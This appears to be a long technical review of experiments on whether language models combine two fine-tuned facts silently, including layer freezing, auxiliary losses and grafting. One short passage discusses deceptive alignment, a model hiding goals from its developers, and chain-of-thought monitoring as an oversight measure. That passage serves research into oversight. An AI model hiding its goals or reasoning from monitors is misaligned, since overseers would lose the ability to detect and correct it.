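Llama's and Qwen's loss on the correct city was nearly the same as their loss on a city taken from another test question, so they gave "Showing" about as much probability as any other answer. This was true throughout training, so there is no sign that either model ever had the ability to combine the facts silently and then lost it, as Zhang and Chen's transformer did.

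The result for GPT-4o is a little weaker. The researchers could not compute its loss, and its CoT accuracy was lower than that of the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service caused the lower accuracy, since an earlier comparison found that GPT-4o generalized worse from newly taught facts than GPT-4o-mini did. GPT-4o may therefore have learned the facts it had to combine less well.

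All four models went through the training data only once. For Llama, this meant about 4,300 updates on 16 examples each, with each single fact appearing 30 times, worded differently each time. That was enough to learn the facts and use them in writing, but much longer training might still produce silent composition.

The training mixture could also have caused the failure. Half of the two-hop examples spelled out the intermediate step, which might have taught the model to depend on writing it. The researchers therefore trained Llama on two reduced mixtures, one without the CoT examples and one with only the one-hop questions. Both times, it learned the single facts about as well as before, but its no-CoT answers stayed at chance, so the CoT examples were not suppressing an ability the model otherwise had. The 13,500 direct answers in the full mixture did not help either, as the model did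 no better on new triplets than when it had seen none.

Accuracy with CoT fell in both reduced mixtures, so only the full mixture shows a model that can combine the facts in writing but not silently. One of the researchers later recalled that they had also tried teaching the single facts first and then the direct answers, without success.

### Putting the facts in the right layers

The network may fail to combine the two facts if it stores them in the wrong order, with Hay's birth city in lower layers than Russ's spouse. But Balesni and colleagues argue that order alone should not produce a score near zero, because random placement would still put about half of all pairs in the right order.

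With 32 layers, the exact figure is 48%, because two facts sometimes fall into the same layer. Extra copies of a fact raise this figure. With two copies of each fact, a question fails only if both copies of the second fact lie below both copies of the first. That is one of six equally likely arrangements, so about 83% of questions should work.

The weak point in this argument is its assumption that the facts are placed in layers at random. Factual recall seems to depend heavily on a limited range of MLP layers. If fine-tuning wrote all the new facts into the same few layers, one retrieval would have little room to finish before the next had to begin. Most pairs would then fail, and layer placement could explain a very low score after all.

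The researchers tested this directly by controlling which layers could learn which facts. They trained Llama in stages:

1. It learned the first facts, such as Russ's spouse, while only layers 0 to 12 could change.
2. It learned the second facts, such as Hay's birth city, while only layers 12 to 24 could change.
3. It learned the two-hop examples, with and without CoT, while all layers could change.

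A model that trains on one kind of example tends to forget what it learned from another, so the researchers repeated the three stages once. They also trained a comparison model in the same stages with all layers free to change, to check that training in stages did little damage by itself.

The model still could not answer the two-hop questions without CoT. This is better evidence against the layer-order explanation than the 50% argument because it doesn't assume random placement. It is still not conclusive, because training only layers 0 to 12 doesn't guarantee that "Hay" is available by layer 12. The trained layers might add some signal about Russ that the frozen layers above turn into the name "Hay" much later. The first fact would then be stored in the right layers but retrieved too late to use in the second hop.

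Correct placement could also fail to help for a second reason. During training, layers 12 to 24 learned to produce "Showing" when the word "Hay" was in the text. In the two-hop question, lower layers would have to retrieve "Hay", and the resulting vector may differ from the one produced when the word is in the text. The researchers themselves came to suspect such a mismatch.

### Rewarding the model for finding the bridge entity

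The other attempted fix changed what the model was trained to do. The usual loss depends only on the answer, so it does not penalize memorizing a link from Russ to Showing. With CoT examples, the loss also covers the written intermediate step, which may be why they teach the model a method that works on new triplets.

Balesni and colleagues tried to give silent reasoning the same kind of guidance by adding a second term to the loss:

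L = L_LM + c · L_aux

L_LM is the usual language-modelling loss. L_aux is an auxiliary loss, weighted by c, that is low when a chosen internal vector h represents the bridge entity. The researchers took h at the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge entity. In a question about the spouse of the singer of "Imagine", that is the last token of the song title. After trying several layers, they chose the output of block 10 of 32.

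They measured the match between h and the bridge entity in two ways:

- The "logit lens" treats h as if it had already come out of the last layer and converts it into probabilities for the next token. L_aux is then −ln p, where p is the probability of the bridge entity's name. The best value of c was 0.01.
- The "embed lens" compares h with the vector that represents the bridge entity's name when it first enters the network. L_aux is the negative of the cosine similarity, a measure that equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. The best value of c was 0.1.

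Both versions worked on the training questions, where the model learned to produce the bridge entity at block 10, but neither worked on new ones. For undemonstrated triplets, the logit-lens loss stayed around 10, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000 for the correct name. The cosine similarity was around 0.2, also close to chance. Accuracy without CoT did not improve.

The likely reason is the same kind of memorization that the auxiliary loss was meant to prevent. The training data contained 450 demonstrated triplets, and the model could satisfy the loss by memorizing which name should appear at block 10 for each one, without using the fact it relied on to answer "Who is Russ's spouse?" The model had memorized no such link for people in undemonstrated triplets, so block 10 produced nothing useful for them, even though the model could name their spouses when asked.

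This makes the negative result less informative than it looks. The experiment was meant to test whether a model could complete the second hop if it had the bridge entity early enough. On the test questions, the model never had it early, so the experiment didn't test this.

The researchers point out that even a version that generalized might not have been enough, because L_aux rewards the model for reaching Hay, not for using Hay to look up a city. They suggest a loss that also rewards the model when the bridge vector influences the final answer. Training on this loss requires second-order gradients (derivatives of derivatives), which are hard to compute for a large model spread over many processors.

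### Both facts in one training document

Llama's accuracy without CoT rose above chance when Balesni and colleagues always put both facts about a triplet in the same training document and changed nothing else. Russ's spouse came first and Hay's birth city second, an order they kept because of the reversal curse.

Facts in ordinary documents are rarely next to each other, so the researchers also put other material between the two facts. One version added details about the couple, such as their heights and a shared love of climbing. Another added facts about other triplets, so a document might list the spouses of Virgin, Russ, View and Just, and then say where each spouse was born.

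| Position of the two facts in training | No-CoT accuracy | No-CoT loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separate documents | Chance | Chance |
| Same document, side by side | Above chance | Better than chance |
| Same document, details about the couple in between | About the same as side by side | Better than chance |
| Same document, facts about 3 other triplets in between | Lower, but above chance | Better than chance |
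| Same document, facts about 10 other triplets in between | Chance | Better than chance |

The researchers at first described these results as latent two-hop reasoning, but they also recognized that the model could have learned a direct link from "Russ" to "Showing".

One reader raised this objection in an online discussion, pointing out that a model could learn which names and cities appear in the same document without learning who was married to whom. Such a model would still beat chance, in both accuracy and loss, when the document contained three other triplets. The reader proposed a stricter baseline, the score of a model that picks at random among the cities in the right document. With four triplets in a document, that baseline is 25%, while the reported accuracy was only about 5%.

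One of the researchers agreed that success after same-document training probably shouldn't count as true reasoning, and wished they had made the comparison. The reader then reran the version with three other triplets. One run reached about 25%, which made the reader much more confident that the model was combining facts. The researcher replied that results vary a lot between runs and that the paper had averaged three runs.

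The rerun is weaker evidence than the reader thought, because the association baseline also predicts 25%. Distinguishing association from more specific learning requires checking the wrong answers, as the reader later suggested. If the model has only linked the document to four cities, it should give the three wrong cities, combined, about three times as often as the right one. If it gives the right city 25% of the time and rarely gives the other three, it has learned something more specific about Russ and Showing.

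Even the same-document result might not reflect composition. Suppose that each of the 30 documents about Russ contained a different random selection of other triplets. "Showing" would then be the only city to appear with Russ every time, so the model could favour it by simple association. Adding a decoy, such as the city where Hay works, to every document about Russ could help separate the two explanations, because association alone would then give the model little reason to prefer the birth city. Until someone runs such a test, the same-document result shows that models can learn the answer from these documents, but not how they find it.

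### Both facts in the prompt

In the other setting that worked, Llama did not have to learn any facts, because Balesni and colleagues put them in the prompt. They added facts about ten distractor triplets and asked for the birth city of the first person's spouse. They chose new distractors for each question and shuffled the order of the facts. Llama answered some of these questions correctly without fine-tuning or CoT. The appropriate baseline is about 9%, the accuracy of a model that picks one of the eleven cities in the prompt at random.

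The model cannot use shortcuts learned in training here, because it has never seen these facts and all eleven cities appear in the same prompt. But the task is also easier, because the model does not have to retrieve anything from its parameters. It can use attention to find "Hay" next to "Russ" and then "Showing" next to another mention of "Hay". Success therefore shows that the model can handle the form of the question and can link two facts in a single pass when both are available as text, but not that it can link two facts stored in its parameters.

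A later study seems at first to contradict even this limited success. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) mostly tested models on real historical dates, but they also gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct invented facts in the prompt. They first asked the model about each fact separately and kept only the 36 of 165 questions for which it got every fact right. They reported that it got 88.9% of these 36 wrong, and concluded that it mainly struggled to combine facts rather than to look them up.

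Russ and Hay's questions require two lookups, and the second one returns the answer. The questions from Yu and colleagues instead involve chains of family relations, relative positions of objects, and numerical offsets. A model may have to work out a new relationship or do arithmetic at each step, so it can read every fact correctly and still fail. Qwen answered no questions correctly on the numerical chains, which probably reflects its arithmetic more than its ability to link facts. Yu and colleagues also didn't design their study around immediate answers. Their standard prompt asks for one to four sentences of reasoning before the answer.

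The reported failure rate is also hard to reconcile with the study's own numbers. The following table converts its percentages into counts:

| Task | Questions | Answered correctly | All sub-questions correct | Reported failures among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship, mother's side | 33 | 24 | 8 | 5 |
| Kinship, father's side | 33 | 26 | 9 | 6 |
| Spatial, eastward | 33 | 32 | 12 | 11 |
| Spatial, northward | 33 | 31 | 6 | 5 |
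| Numerical | 33 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 165 | 113 | 36 | 32 |

Qwen gave only one wrong answer in total on the eastward questions, so it can't have failed 11 of the 12 that passed the check. The northward questions have the same problem, with two wrong answers but five reported failures. The failures in the individual rows also add up to 28, not 32.

The last column may mistakenly count successes for the kinship and spatial tasks. This is only a guess, but it would fit the overall accuracies and reduce the failure rate from 89% to 25%. Either way, the model answered 113 of the 165 questions (68%) correctly, so it is hard to accept that it was rarely able to combine facts from the prompt.

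The check on the sub-questions looks doubtful as well. Qwen answered 32 eastward questions correctly, but according to the check it knew all the necessary facts for only 12 of them, even though the facts were in the prompt. The scoring may be part of the reason. Yu and colleagues used another language model as the judge, and on questions about historical dates, it accepted only 56.5% of the answers that a human annotator considered correct. A judge that strict could easily reject one of several correct sub-answers and so exclude the whole question. The study is therefore weak evidence against the success that Balesni and colleagues found with facts in the prompt.

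### From a "curse" to a narrower claim

The first version of the paper, *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), suggested that the failure might be a fundamental limitation of language models, like the reversal curse. It cited leading models' failures on many categories of real-world questions as further evidence.

The paper argued that such a limitation might make AI agents easier to oversee and deceptive alignment less dangerous. A deceptively aligned model hides goals that differ from those its developers intended, and it might need to reason silently to pursue them.

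The researchers later warned, in a notice at the top of the paper, that recent research had produced contradictory evidence. They advised readers to wait for a major revision before citing the work or building on it. This in effect withdrew the paper's general claim, though it was not a formal retraction.

The revision, published in 2025 as *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, still reported that models failed to combine two invented facts from separate documents and that two attempts to fix this did not work. But models could combine an invented fact with a natural one they had learned separately, so a general inability to combine separately learned facts could no longer explain the failure.

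Balesni and colleagues also became more cautious about what experiments like theirs can show. They now argue that a model may fail in an artificial setting even if it has the ability being tested, and that success on real-world questions may exaggerate that ability because the facts could have appeared together in training. To find out whether humans can oversee AI agents by reading their chain of thought, they recommend a direct test in which agents attempt realistic tasks while another model monitors what they write.

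## Results when one fact is invented and the other is known from pretraining

In the revised paper, Balesni and colleagues added a semi-synthetic test, in which the first fact is invented and the second is natural. For example, they taught Llama 3 8B Instruct that the favourite programming language of a fictional woman, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, is Scala, and then asked who created her favourite language. Llama could learn about Nadia only from fine-tuning, but it could have learned from pretraining that Martin Odersky created Scala.

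The researchers wanted to find out whether fine-tuning itself caused the earlier failure. If fine-tuning stores facts in an unusual form, a model might fail to combine two fine-tuned facts but still combine ordinary ones. Their design follows an experiment in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2025), which also examines which layers have to learn the new fact.

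Balesni and colleagues made 17 datasets of about 20 facts each. Each dataset linked fictional people to real things of one kind, such as programming languages or countries. The researchers trained three separate models on each dataset, 51 in total. They then asked each model about two to four attributes of the real things, with questions such as "Consider the favorite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen. What is its release year?" The datasets had 63 types of question in total.

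Llama did better on two-hop questions without CoT than in the fully synthetic test, even though this time the training data contained no two-hop examples. It scored about 20% on these questions, and its loss on the correct answers was well below its loss on shuffled answers, whereas in the fully synthetic test the two losses were nearly the same. It answered more than 99% of the questions about the invented facts correctly and about 65% of those about the natural facts.

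### What an accuracy of 20% means

Llama had learned only about 65% of the natural facts in pretraining, so it could answer at most about 65% of the two-hop questions by combining facts. Its score of 20% is about 31% of that maximum.

Some of the 20% must be lucky guesses, though. Shi's models scored 8% to 9% on a version of this test before they had learned the invented facts. Suppose that Llama guessed correctly 8.5% of the time whenever it failed to combine the facts. If x is the share of questions that it answered by combining them, then

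x + 0.085 × (1 − x) = 0.20

and x is about 0.126. Dividing this by 0.65 gives 19%. So Llama probably combined the two facts in between 19% and 31% of the cases in which it knew both, which corresponds to a compositionality gap of 69% to 81%. Khandelwal and Pavlick found a gap of 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model on questions whose facts were all natural. Their tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an invented first fact may not be much harder to use than a real one.

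These estimates divide one average by another and could hide large differences between questions. Accuracy and loss both varied substantially with the kinds of real entity and answer. Llama may have been fairly reliable on some types of question and hardly ever right on others, much as the models tested on SOCRATES were with countries and years. In an online discussion of the paper, one of the researchers called latent two-hop reasoning unreliable and said they had not meant to suggest that it "just works".

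### Whether shortcuts could explain the score

Nadia's Finnish surname may reveal her country of birth, so the claim that shortcuts are impossible in this experiment depends partly on how Balesni and colleagues matched names with facts, which they do not explain. If they drew from 20 countries at random, Nadia had a 1 in 20 chance of getting Finland, and at least one such match becomes more likely as more names on the list hint at a country. Someone may instead have chosen the name to suit the country. Even if Llama answered every question in the country dataset correctly from surnames alone, the other 16 datasets would still average 15%, assuming all 17 count equally. Other datasets might contain similar hints, though probably weaker ones.

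Shi's baseline is better evidence, because a model can use a surname as a hint before fine-tuning as well as after it. If the names in his version had revealed many answers, his models would have scored much higher before they learned the invented facts. As long as his version used similar names, the hints can't account for the rest of the 20%.

The prompts may also have given away some of the invented facts. Balesni and colleagues say that in all their fine-tuning experiments, the 20 solved examples in each prompt came from the training data. The training data for the semi-synthetic test contained only about 20 facts. Taken literally, this would mean that the prompt often included the fact about Nadia and Scala, so the model could read it instead of recalling it. The researchers probably meant the earlier experiments, because the same passage mentions undemonstrated triplets, which the semi-synthetic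 test does not have. It would still be useful to know what the prompts contained.

Neither doubt applies to the experiments by Feng and colleagues. They randomly paired 20 ordinary English names, such as Grace Miller and Ethan Parker, with 20 large cities. Their test prompts gave the model only the beginning of a sentence to complete.

### Invented facts in either position

Feng and colleagues study what they call out-of-context reasoning, in which a model learns a fact in training and later acts on its implications without seeing the fact in the prompt (the "context"). The invented chatbot Pangolin, which answers in German, was an early example. Models can draw some kinds of implications this way but not others, and the reversal curse is one case in which they fail.

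The researchers made two datasets. In FIRST-HOP, the invented fact comes first in the chain, as in the experiment with Nadia. In SECOND-HOP, the invented fact comes second, after the natural one.

| | FIRST-HOP | SECOND-HOP |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact, taught by fine-tuning | John Doe lives in Tokyo | The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe |
| Natural fact | People in Tokyo speak Japanese | The Senso-ji temple is in Tokyo |
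| Test sentence | The people in the city John Doe is from speak … | The mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji temple is … |
| Correct answer | Japanese | John Doe |

Balesni and colleagues did not test an invented second fact. When a reader asked about this, one of them pointed to SECOND-HOP.

The main model was a version of OLMo 7B saved shortly before the end of pretraining. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned it for eight passes on the 20 facts in one dataset, each in a single wording. At eight facts per update, this took about 20 updates, compared with about 4,300 for Llama in the fully synthetic test.

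They measured success by mean rank. For every test sentence, they sorted the model's 20 possible answers from most to least probable and noted the position of the right one, counting from 0. A perfect model has a mean rank of 0, while random ordering gives 9.5, the average of the numbers from 0 to 19.

Fine-tuning lowered the mean rank of the correct answer from 9.25 to 0.00 for the FIRST-HOP implications and from 9.50 to 1.80 for the SECOND-HOP implications, where a rank of 0 means the correct answer came first. OLMo therefore ranked the right language first for every invented person, although the training data contained no sentence about anyone's language. The drop to 1.80 shows that OLMo also learned a lot about the SECOND-HOP answers, but it doesn't show how often OLMo's first choice was right. A model that always ranked the right name second would have a mean rank of 1 and an accuracy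 of zero.

OLMo scored perfectly on FIRST-HOP, while Llama scored only about 20% on a similar test. One likely reason is that the link between a large city and its language is very well known, whereas Llama didn't even know a third of the natural facts in its test. The measure is also lenient, because all 20 options are languages. Learning that John Doe lives in Tokyo may make everything connected with Japan more probable after his name, which would be enough to rank "Japanese" first. Such an answer still depends on Tokyo, so it isn't a shortcut, but it takes less than retrieving the language people speak there. A stricter test would offer two answers of the same type for the same entity, such as the year a programming language first appeared and the year of its latest version.

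### Which layers have to learn the fact

Feng and colleagues describe fine-tuning as a communication problem in which training writes the new fact into the parameters and some later computation has to find and use it. They divide the network's components into three groups by their role in this process. Each component is an MLP or an attention head (one of the units that make up an attention layer) at a particular layer and token position.

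Informative components store the new fact as a change in their parameters. Upstream components come before them and turn the prompt into something that calls up the stored fact. Downstream components come after them and turn the result into the answer. In FIRST-HOP, the informative components lead from John Doe to Tokyo, and downstream components then use the natural fact to get from Tokyo to Japanese. In SECOND-HOP, upstream components use the natural fact to get from the temple to Tokyo, and the informative components then lead from Tokyo to John Doe.

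To find these components, the researchers compared the model before and after fine-tuning. They let R be the log-probability of the first token of the correct answer, W_C the original parameters of a component C, and W′_C its parameters after fine-tuning. The informative score is

I_C = R[W_C ← W′_C] − R

The arrow means that W′_C replaces W_C while the rest of the model stays as it was before fine-tuning. If this replacement alone makes "Japanese" more probable, the component has stored useful information about John Doe.

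For the downstream score, component C keeps its original parameters but receives the input it would get if all earlier components had their fine-tuned parameters. The score is the rise in R when C's output on this input replaces its usual output. A component that can turn "Tokyo" into "Japanese" scores high because it becomes useful once earlier layers supply "Tokyo".

The upstream score measures how much more a component matters once the later layers have been fine-tuned. Feng and colleagues replace the component's output with its average over the dataset and record how far R falls, once with the original parameters in the later layers and once with the fine-tuned ones. The score is the difference between the two drops. A component that identifies the temple as a place in Tokyo will matter more once the later layers encode who the mayor is. Measuring these effects exactly would take a separate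 run for each component, so the researchers estimate them from gradients, which show how R responds to small changes.

The scores are consistent with retrieval in two steps. In FIRST-HOP, the new fact was stored mostly in the MLPs of the early and middle layers, at the tokens of the person's name. The downstream components were MLPs and attention heads in late layers, at the last token of the prompt. In SECOND-HOP, the upstream components were early and middle MLPs at the landmark's tokens, and the new fact was stored in late MLPs at the last token. In both datasets, some late attention heads also stored part of the new facts.

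Because these scores are approximate, Feng and colleagues also tested the result directly. They prevented either the first 24 of OLMo's 32 layers or the last 8 from changing during fine-tuning, and got the following mean ranks:

| Layers that could not change | FIRST-HOP facts | FIRST-HOP implications | SECOND-HOP facts | SECOND-HOP implications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
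| First 24 | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

OLMo could learn the facts perfectly in either the first 24 layers or the last 8. Facts in the first 24 layers were available as a first hop but almost useless as a second hop, and the opposite was true for facts in the last 8. One-hop questions alone would not have revealed this difference between the models.

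The second-hop result even improved, from 1.80 to 0.50, when the early layers could not change. Presumably the late layers then had to learn the whole fact, whereas in normal fine-tuning the early layers learn much of it. Another test supports this. The researchers fine-tuned all the layers and then reset some of them to their original parameters. When they reset the first 24, the mean rank of the FIRST-HOP facts rose from 0.00 to 5.10, so OLMo had largely forgotten them. When they reset the last 8, the mean rank stayed at 0.00. Fine-tuning spreads a fact over the whole network but stores most of it in the early and middle layers.

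A question may need a fact as either its first or its second hop, so a model has to store the fact in two places during training to handle both. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* supports a similar conclusion with evidence about how much transformers of different sizes can learn. Models seemed to need to learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions silently, but not to answer them with CoT.

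The freezing experiment also weakens one of the negative results in the fully synthetic test. When Balesni and colleagues tried to put Llama's facts in the right order, they taught it the second facts in layers 12 to 24. In OLMo, which also has 32 layers, a new fact was of little use as a second hop unless the last 8 layers were trainable. Llama may be organized differently, but if it is similar, the attempted fix put Hay's birth city in layers too early to help.

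### How a model learns to use new facts

Even when a fact is stored in the right layers, the rest of the network has to be able to use it, and fine-tuning on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" doesn't train it to do so. Feng and colleagues suggest that models acquire this ability in pretraining, whenever they are trained on an implication of a fact they have already learned. Suppose a model has learned that a singer lives in Tokyo, and is then trained on a sentence about her speaking Japanese with her neighbours. It could memorize the new sentence as a separate fact. But it could also predict the sentence from the fact about Tokyo, and training would strengthen the components that make this prediction possible. If the sentence about her language came first, the model could only memorize it, because it would have no stored fact to predict it from.

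This hypothesis predicts that the order of the training data matters. To test it, the researchers invented an implication that could not have been in OLMo's pretraining data. They randomly assigned an animal to each of the 20 cities, such as the tiger to Tokyo, and made up two relations, "dax" and "wug", so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the ...". For 80 invented people, they trained OLMo on both sentences in one of three orders: all the "dax" facts first, all the "wug" implications first, or everything mixed. Each sentence appeared eight times in every version. They then taught the model only the "dax" facts about 20 new people and checked whether it could name the right animals.

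OLMo learned the 80 people's facts and implications in all three orders, but it was significantly worse at drawing implications about the new people when the implications had come first than with either of the other orders. Even then, the mean rank improved a little, and Feng and colleagues take this as a sign of an additional mechanism that they have not identified.

This experiment is closer to a fully synthetic test than its authors note. No training sentence links the tiger to Tokyo. OLMo could infer this invented link only from the people who "dax" Tokyo and "wug" the tiger, and then had to apply it to a new person with an invented connection to the city. So it combined two things it had learned only in the experiment. However, Tokyo is a real place, and each city had on average four people whose examples showed the link in use. In the fully synthetic test, Hay is invented, and no two-hop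 training example goes through Hay.

The researchers also tried to isolate what OLMo had learned from the implications, by adding and subtracting parameters. They started from a model that had learned the facts first and the implications second. Subtracting its parameters at the halfway point from those at the end leaves only the changes that it made while learning the implications. They then added these changes to another copy of OLMo, which had learned a different set of facts about the same 80 people:

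W_graft = W_F′ + (W_F,Impl − W_F)

W_F denotes the parameters after training on the original facts, W_F,Impl those after training on the original facts and their implications, and W_F′ those of the copy with the new facts.

If John Doe "daxes" Tokyo in the original facts but Cairo in the new ones, there are two possible outcomes. Should the added changes contain only memorized answers, the model will still connect John Doe with the tiger. Should they contain a general way of getting from a city to its animal, the model will name Cairo's animal instead. As a control, the researchers took the changes from a model that had learned the implications without the facts and could only have memorized them. These are the mean ranks:

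| Model trained on the new facts | New implications | Original implications | New facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without any addition | 9.13 | 8.55 | 0.00 |
| With the graft | 1.13 | 3.30 | 0.10 |
| With the control | 8.38 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

With the graft, OLMo usually ranked the animal that followed from the new facts near the top, though it had never trained on those implications, so it had clearly acquired a procedure that also worked on other facts. It had also memorized some answers, as the 3.30 for the original implications shows. The procedure was harder to locate in particular components. The components that changed in the graft overlapped with those that later acted as downstream components more than chance would predict, but the correlation was weak (r² = 0.10 for MLPs and 0.07 for attention heads).

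### How much depends on the settings

All these results depend strongly on the learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the parameters. OLMo combined facts well at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. At 10⁻⁵ it learned the facts just as well but was considerably worse at inferring their implications. Feng and colleagues tried four learning rates and four lengths of training, with five runs each, and based their main results on the rates at which composition was most reliable. This is reasonable for studying how composition works, but it makes the perfect FIRST-HOP score a best case rather than the result of a typical fine-tuning run.

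The effects were weaker in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B, and depended even more on the settings. All three could use an invented fact as a first hop at some learning rate. They were worse at using one as a second hop, though their mean ranks improved significantly in every run. The graft also worked less well. Even at each model's best setting, the mean rank for the new implications was 3.7 in Llama, 4.6 in Qwen and 5.2 in Gemma, compared with 1.5 in OLMo. The three models were also better at the original implications than at the new ones, so they seem to have relied more on memorized answers.

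Balesni and colleagues consider Feng and colleagues' design well controlled, but they also urge caution about the results because the bridge entity in both datasets is always a city, and models may have had unusually good practice with cities in pretraining. The 17 datasets were meant to fill this gap, and they show that composition isn't limited to cities. The earlier study is broader in other respects, since it tested both positions and four models, while Balesni and colleagues' semi-synthetic result comes from Llama 3 8B alone.

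The sensitivity to the learning rate raises an obvious question about the fully synthetic test, because the training recipes differed in several ways:

| | Fully synthetic test (Llama) | Semi-synthetic test (Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts per model | 1,386 | About 20 |
| Wordings of each fact | 30 | 1 |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 20 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Two-hop examples in training | Yes | No |
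| Bridge entity | Invented | Real |

Llama may have failed to combine Russ and Hay's facts only because the learning rate was 13 times as high. Balesni and colleagues write in a footnote that neither the learning rate, the number of passes, nor the paraphrases explained the difference between the two tests, but they base this on preliminary experiments and give no figures. Without that finding, the difference could be a side effect of the training recipe. The footnote also doesn't address the number of facts, which was about 70 times as large in the fully synthetic test.

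### The puzzle

If the footnote is right, the results are hard to reconcile. The failure with Russ and Hay would make sense if fine-tuning stored facts in a form that a model can recite but not combine with anything else, but then Llama should not have been able to get from Nadia to Scala's creator. Balesni and colleagues make this point too, and were surprised that the semi-synthetic test worked.

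Llama's failure to combine two invented facts is probably not just a result of fine-tuned facts being less reliable. If Llama could use an invented fact in only a fifth of cases, in either position, and the two hops succeeded or failed independently, it should still combine two invented facts in about 4% of cases, or roughly 10 of the 243 test questions. It answered none of the 243 correctly, and its loss was no better than chance.

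The position of the invented fact doesn't explain the failure either, at least in OLMo, which could use an invented fact as a first hop ("John Doe lives in Tokyo") and, less reliably, as a second hop ("The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe"). A lack of practice also doesn't fully explain it. One of the researchers behind the study of information content commented that, in their own work with synthetic data, a model could combine two facts only if the first had appeared in training as the first hop of another two-hop question, and the second as a second hop. The natural fact about Scala may well have appeared in such questions during pretraining, but the fact about Nadia had not, and Llama could still use it.

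A model can learn an invented fact from a few repetitions of one sentence and silently combine it with a fact it knows from pretraining. When both facts are invented, it learns both but cannot combine them without writing out its reasoning. Asked about this difference, one of the Balesni et al. researchers said they had no good explanation.

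## Storing, extracting and manipulating facts about invented people

Llama had been trained on a large part of the internet before it was taught about Russ, Hay or Nadia, and outside researchers can't say exactly how that earlier training affected its use of those facts. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li avoided this problem in two 2023 papers, Parts 3.1 and 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models*. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, so they controlled every fact in the training data.

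The main dataset has 100,000 people. Each has a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. A program picks the first five at random. The work city depends on the employer, since everyone works at company headquarters. The program then writes a six-sentence biography, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, studied communications at MIT, and works for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. In the basic version, each person has one biography, the attributes always come in this order, and the name appears only in the first sentence.

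The universities and companies are real, but a model trained from scratch has no other information about them. The biographies average 73 tokens, so everything the model could learn from them fits into about 7.3 million tokens, which a researcher can easily search. Part 4.1 of the series still used these biographies in late 2025, with up to 2 million people, to compare network designs.

This dataset separates storing, extracting and manipulating facts, which tests of ordinary models tend to conflate. A model has stored a biography if it can recite the text. It can extract a fact if it can answer a direct question, such as what Anya's major was. It can manipulate a fact if it can compute something from it, such as whether Anya was born in an even month.

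### Reciting a biography without answering questions about it

Allen-Zhu and Li trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on the basic biographies for 540 passes. It then predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. Next, they fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people, to teach it the question format, and tested it on questions about the other half. The training data included the biographies of these held-out people but no questions about them.

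The model answered 9.7% of those questions correctly, an average raised by its 33% accuracy on birth dates, which come right after the name. A model that always answers "New York" gets 13.7% of the work cities right, because many of the companies have their headquarters there. If this model also got 13.7% of them right, it averaged about 3% on the other four attributes.

When the researchers let all the model's parameters change, it answered nearly every question about the people in the training half, so the questions themselves weren't the difficulty. A larger model, with 682 million parameters, still failed after 1,350 passes through the biographies.

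Accuracy on held-out people rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies, each worded differently and with its sentences shuffled. Shuffling seems to have mattered more than wording. Accuracy was 41% with five wordings in a fixed order, and 70% with the same six sentences in five different orders.

Varying some people's biographies also helped the model answer questions about people whose biographies had not changed. The researchers added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five shuffled versions of their biography, then fine-tuned the model only on questions about these celebrities. Accuracy for the original people, who had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Replacing the celebrities with ordinary text had no such effect. Whether a model can use a fact therefore depends partly on how it learned other facts of the same kind.

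Another remedy was to mix questions about half of the people in with the biographies from the beginning. This gave 86.6% accuracy without any rewriting. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the model to a student who studies old exam papers, because it first learned the answers and then connected them with the biographies.

Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, found the same gap between reciting and answering in pretrained models, so it is not limited to very small models trained from scratch. They fine-tuned three models with about 3 to 4 billion parameters on fixed-order biographies of 10,000 invented people. Models that saw the biographies and questions together scored over 38 percentage points higher on held-out people than models that saw the biographies first and the questions afterwards, although both had stored the biographies.

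### Where the model encodes an attribute

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out why extraction failed. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a piece of information from a model's internal vectors. They gave the model a biography, stopped just before each of the six attributes, and checked which attributes a probe could already predict.

In the model trained on the basic biographies, the probe could read Anya's employer with only about 2% accuracy until the word just before "Meta Platforms", where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had learned something like "the person born on October 2, 1996, who studied communications at MIT, works for Meta Platforms", instead of linking the employer to her name. That is enough to recite the biography, but not to answer a question that gives only her name. In the model trained on five shuffled versions of each biography, the probe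 could read all six attributes almost perfectly before any of them had appeared in the text.

A second kind of probe gave the model only a person's name. The probe's accuracy closely followed the model's accuracy on questions after fine-tuning, across all versions of the dataset. If training had not tied an attribute to the name, fine-tuning on questions could not make up for that.

Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues found a matching difference in their fine-tuned Llama model. They compared the vector the model forms just before stating a person's job in a biography with the one it forms when answering a question about that job. The two vectors were similar enough to allow recall for 76% of people after mixed training, but for only 20% when the questions came later.

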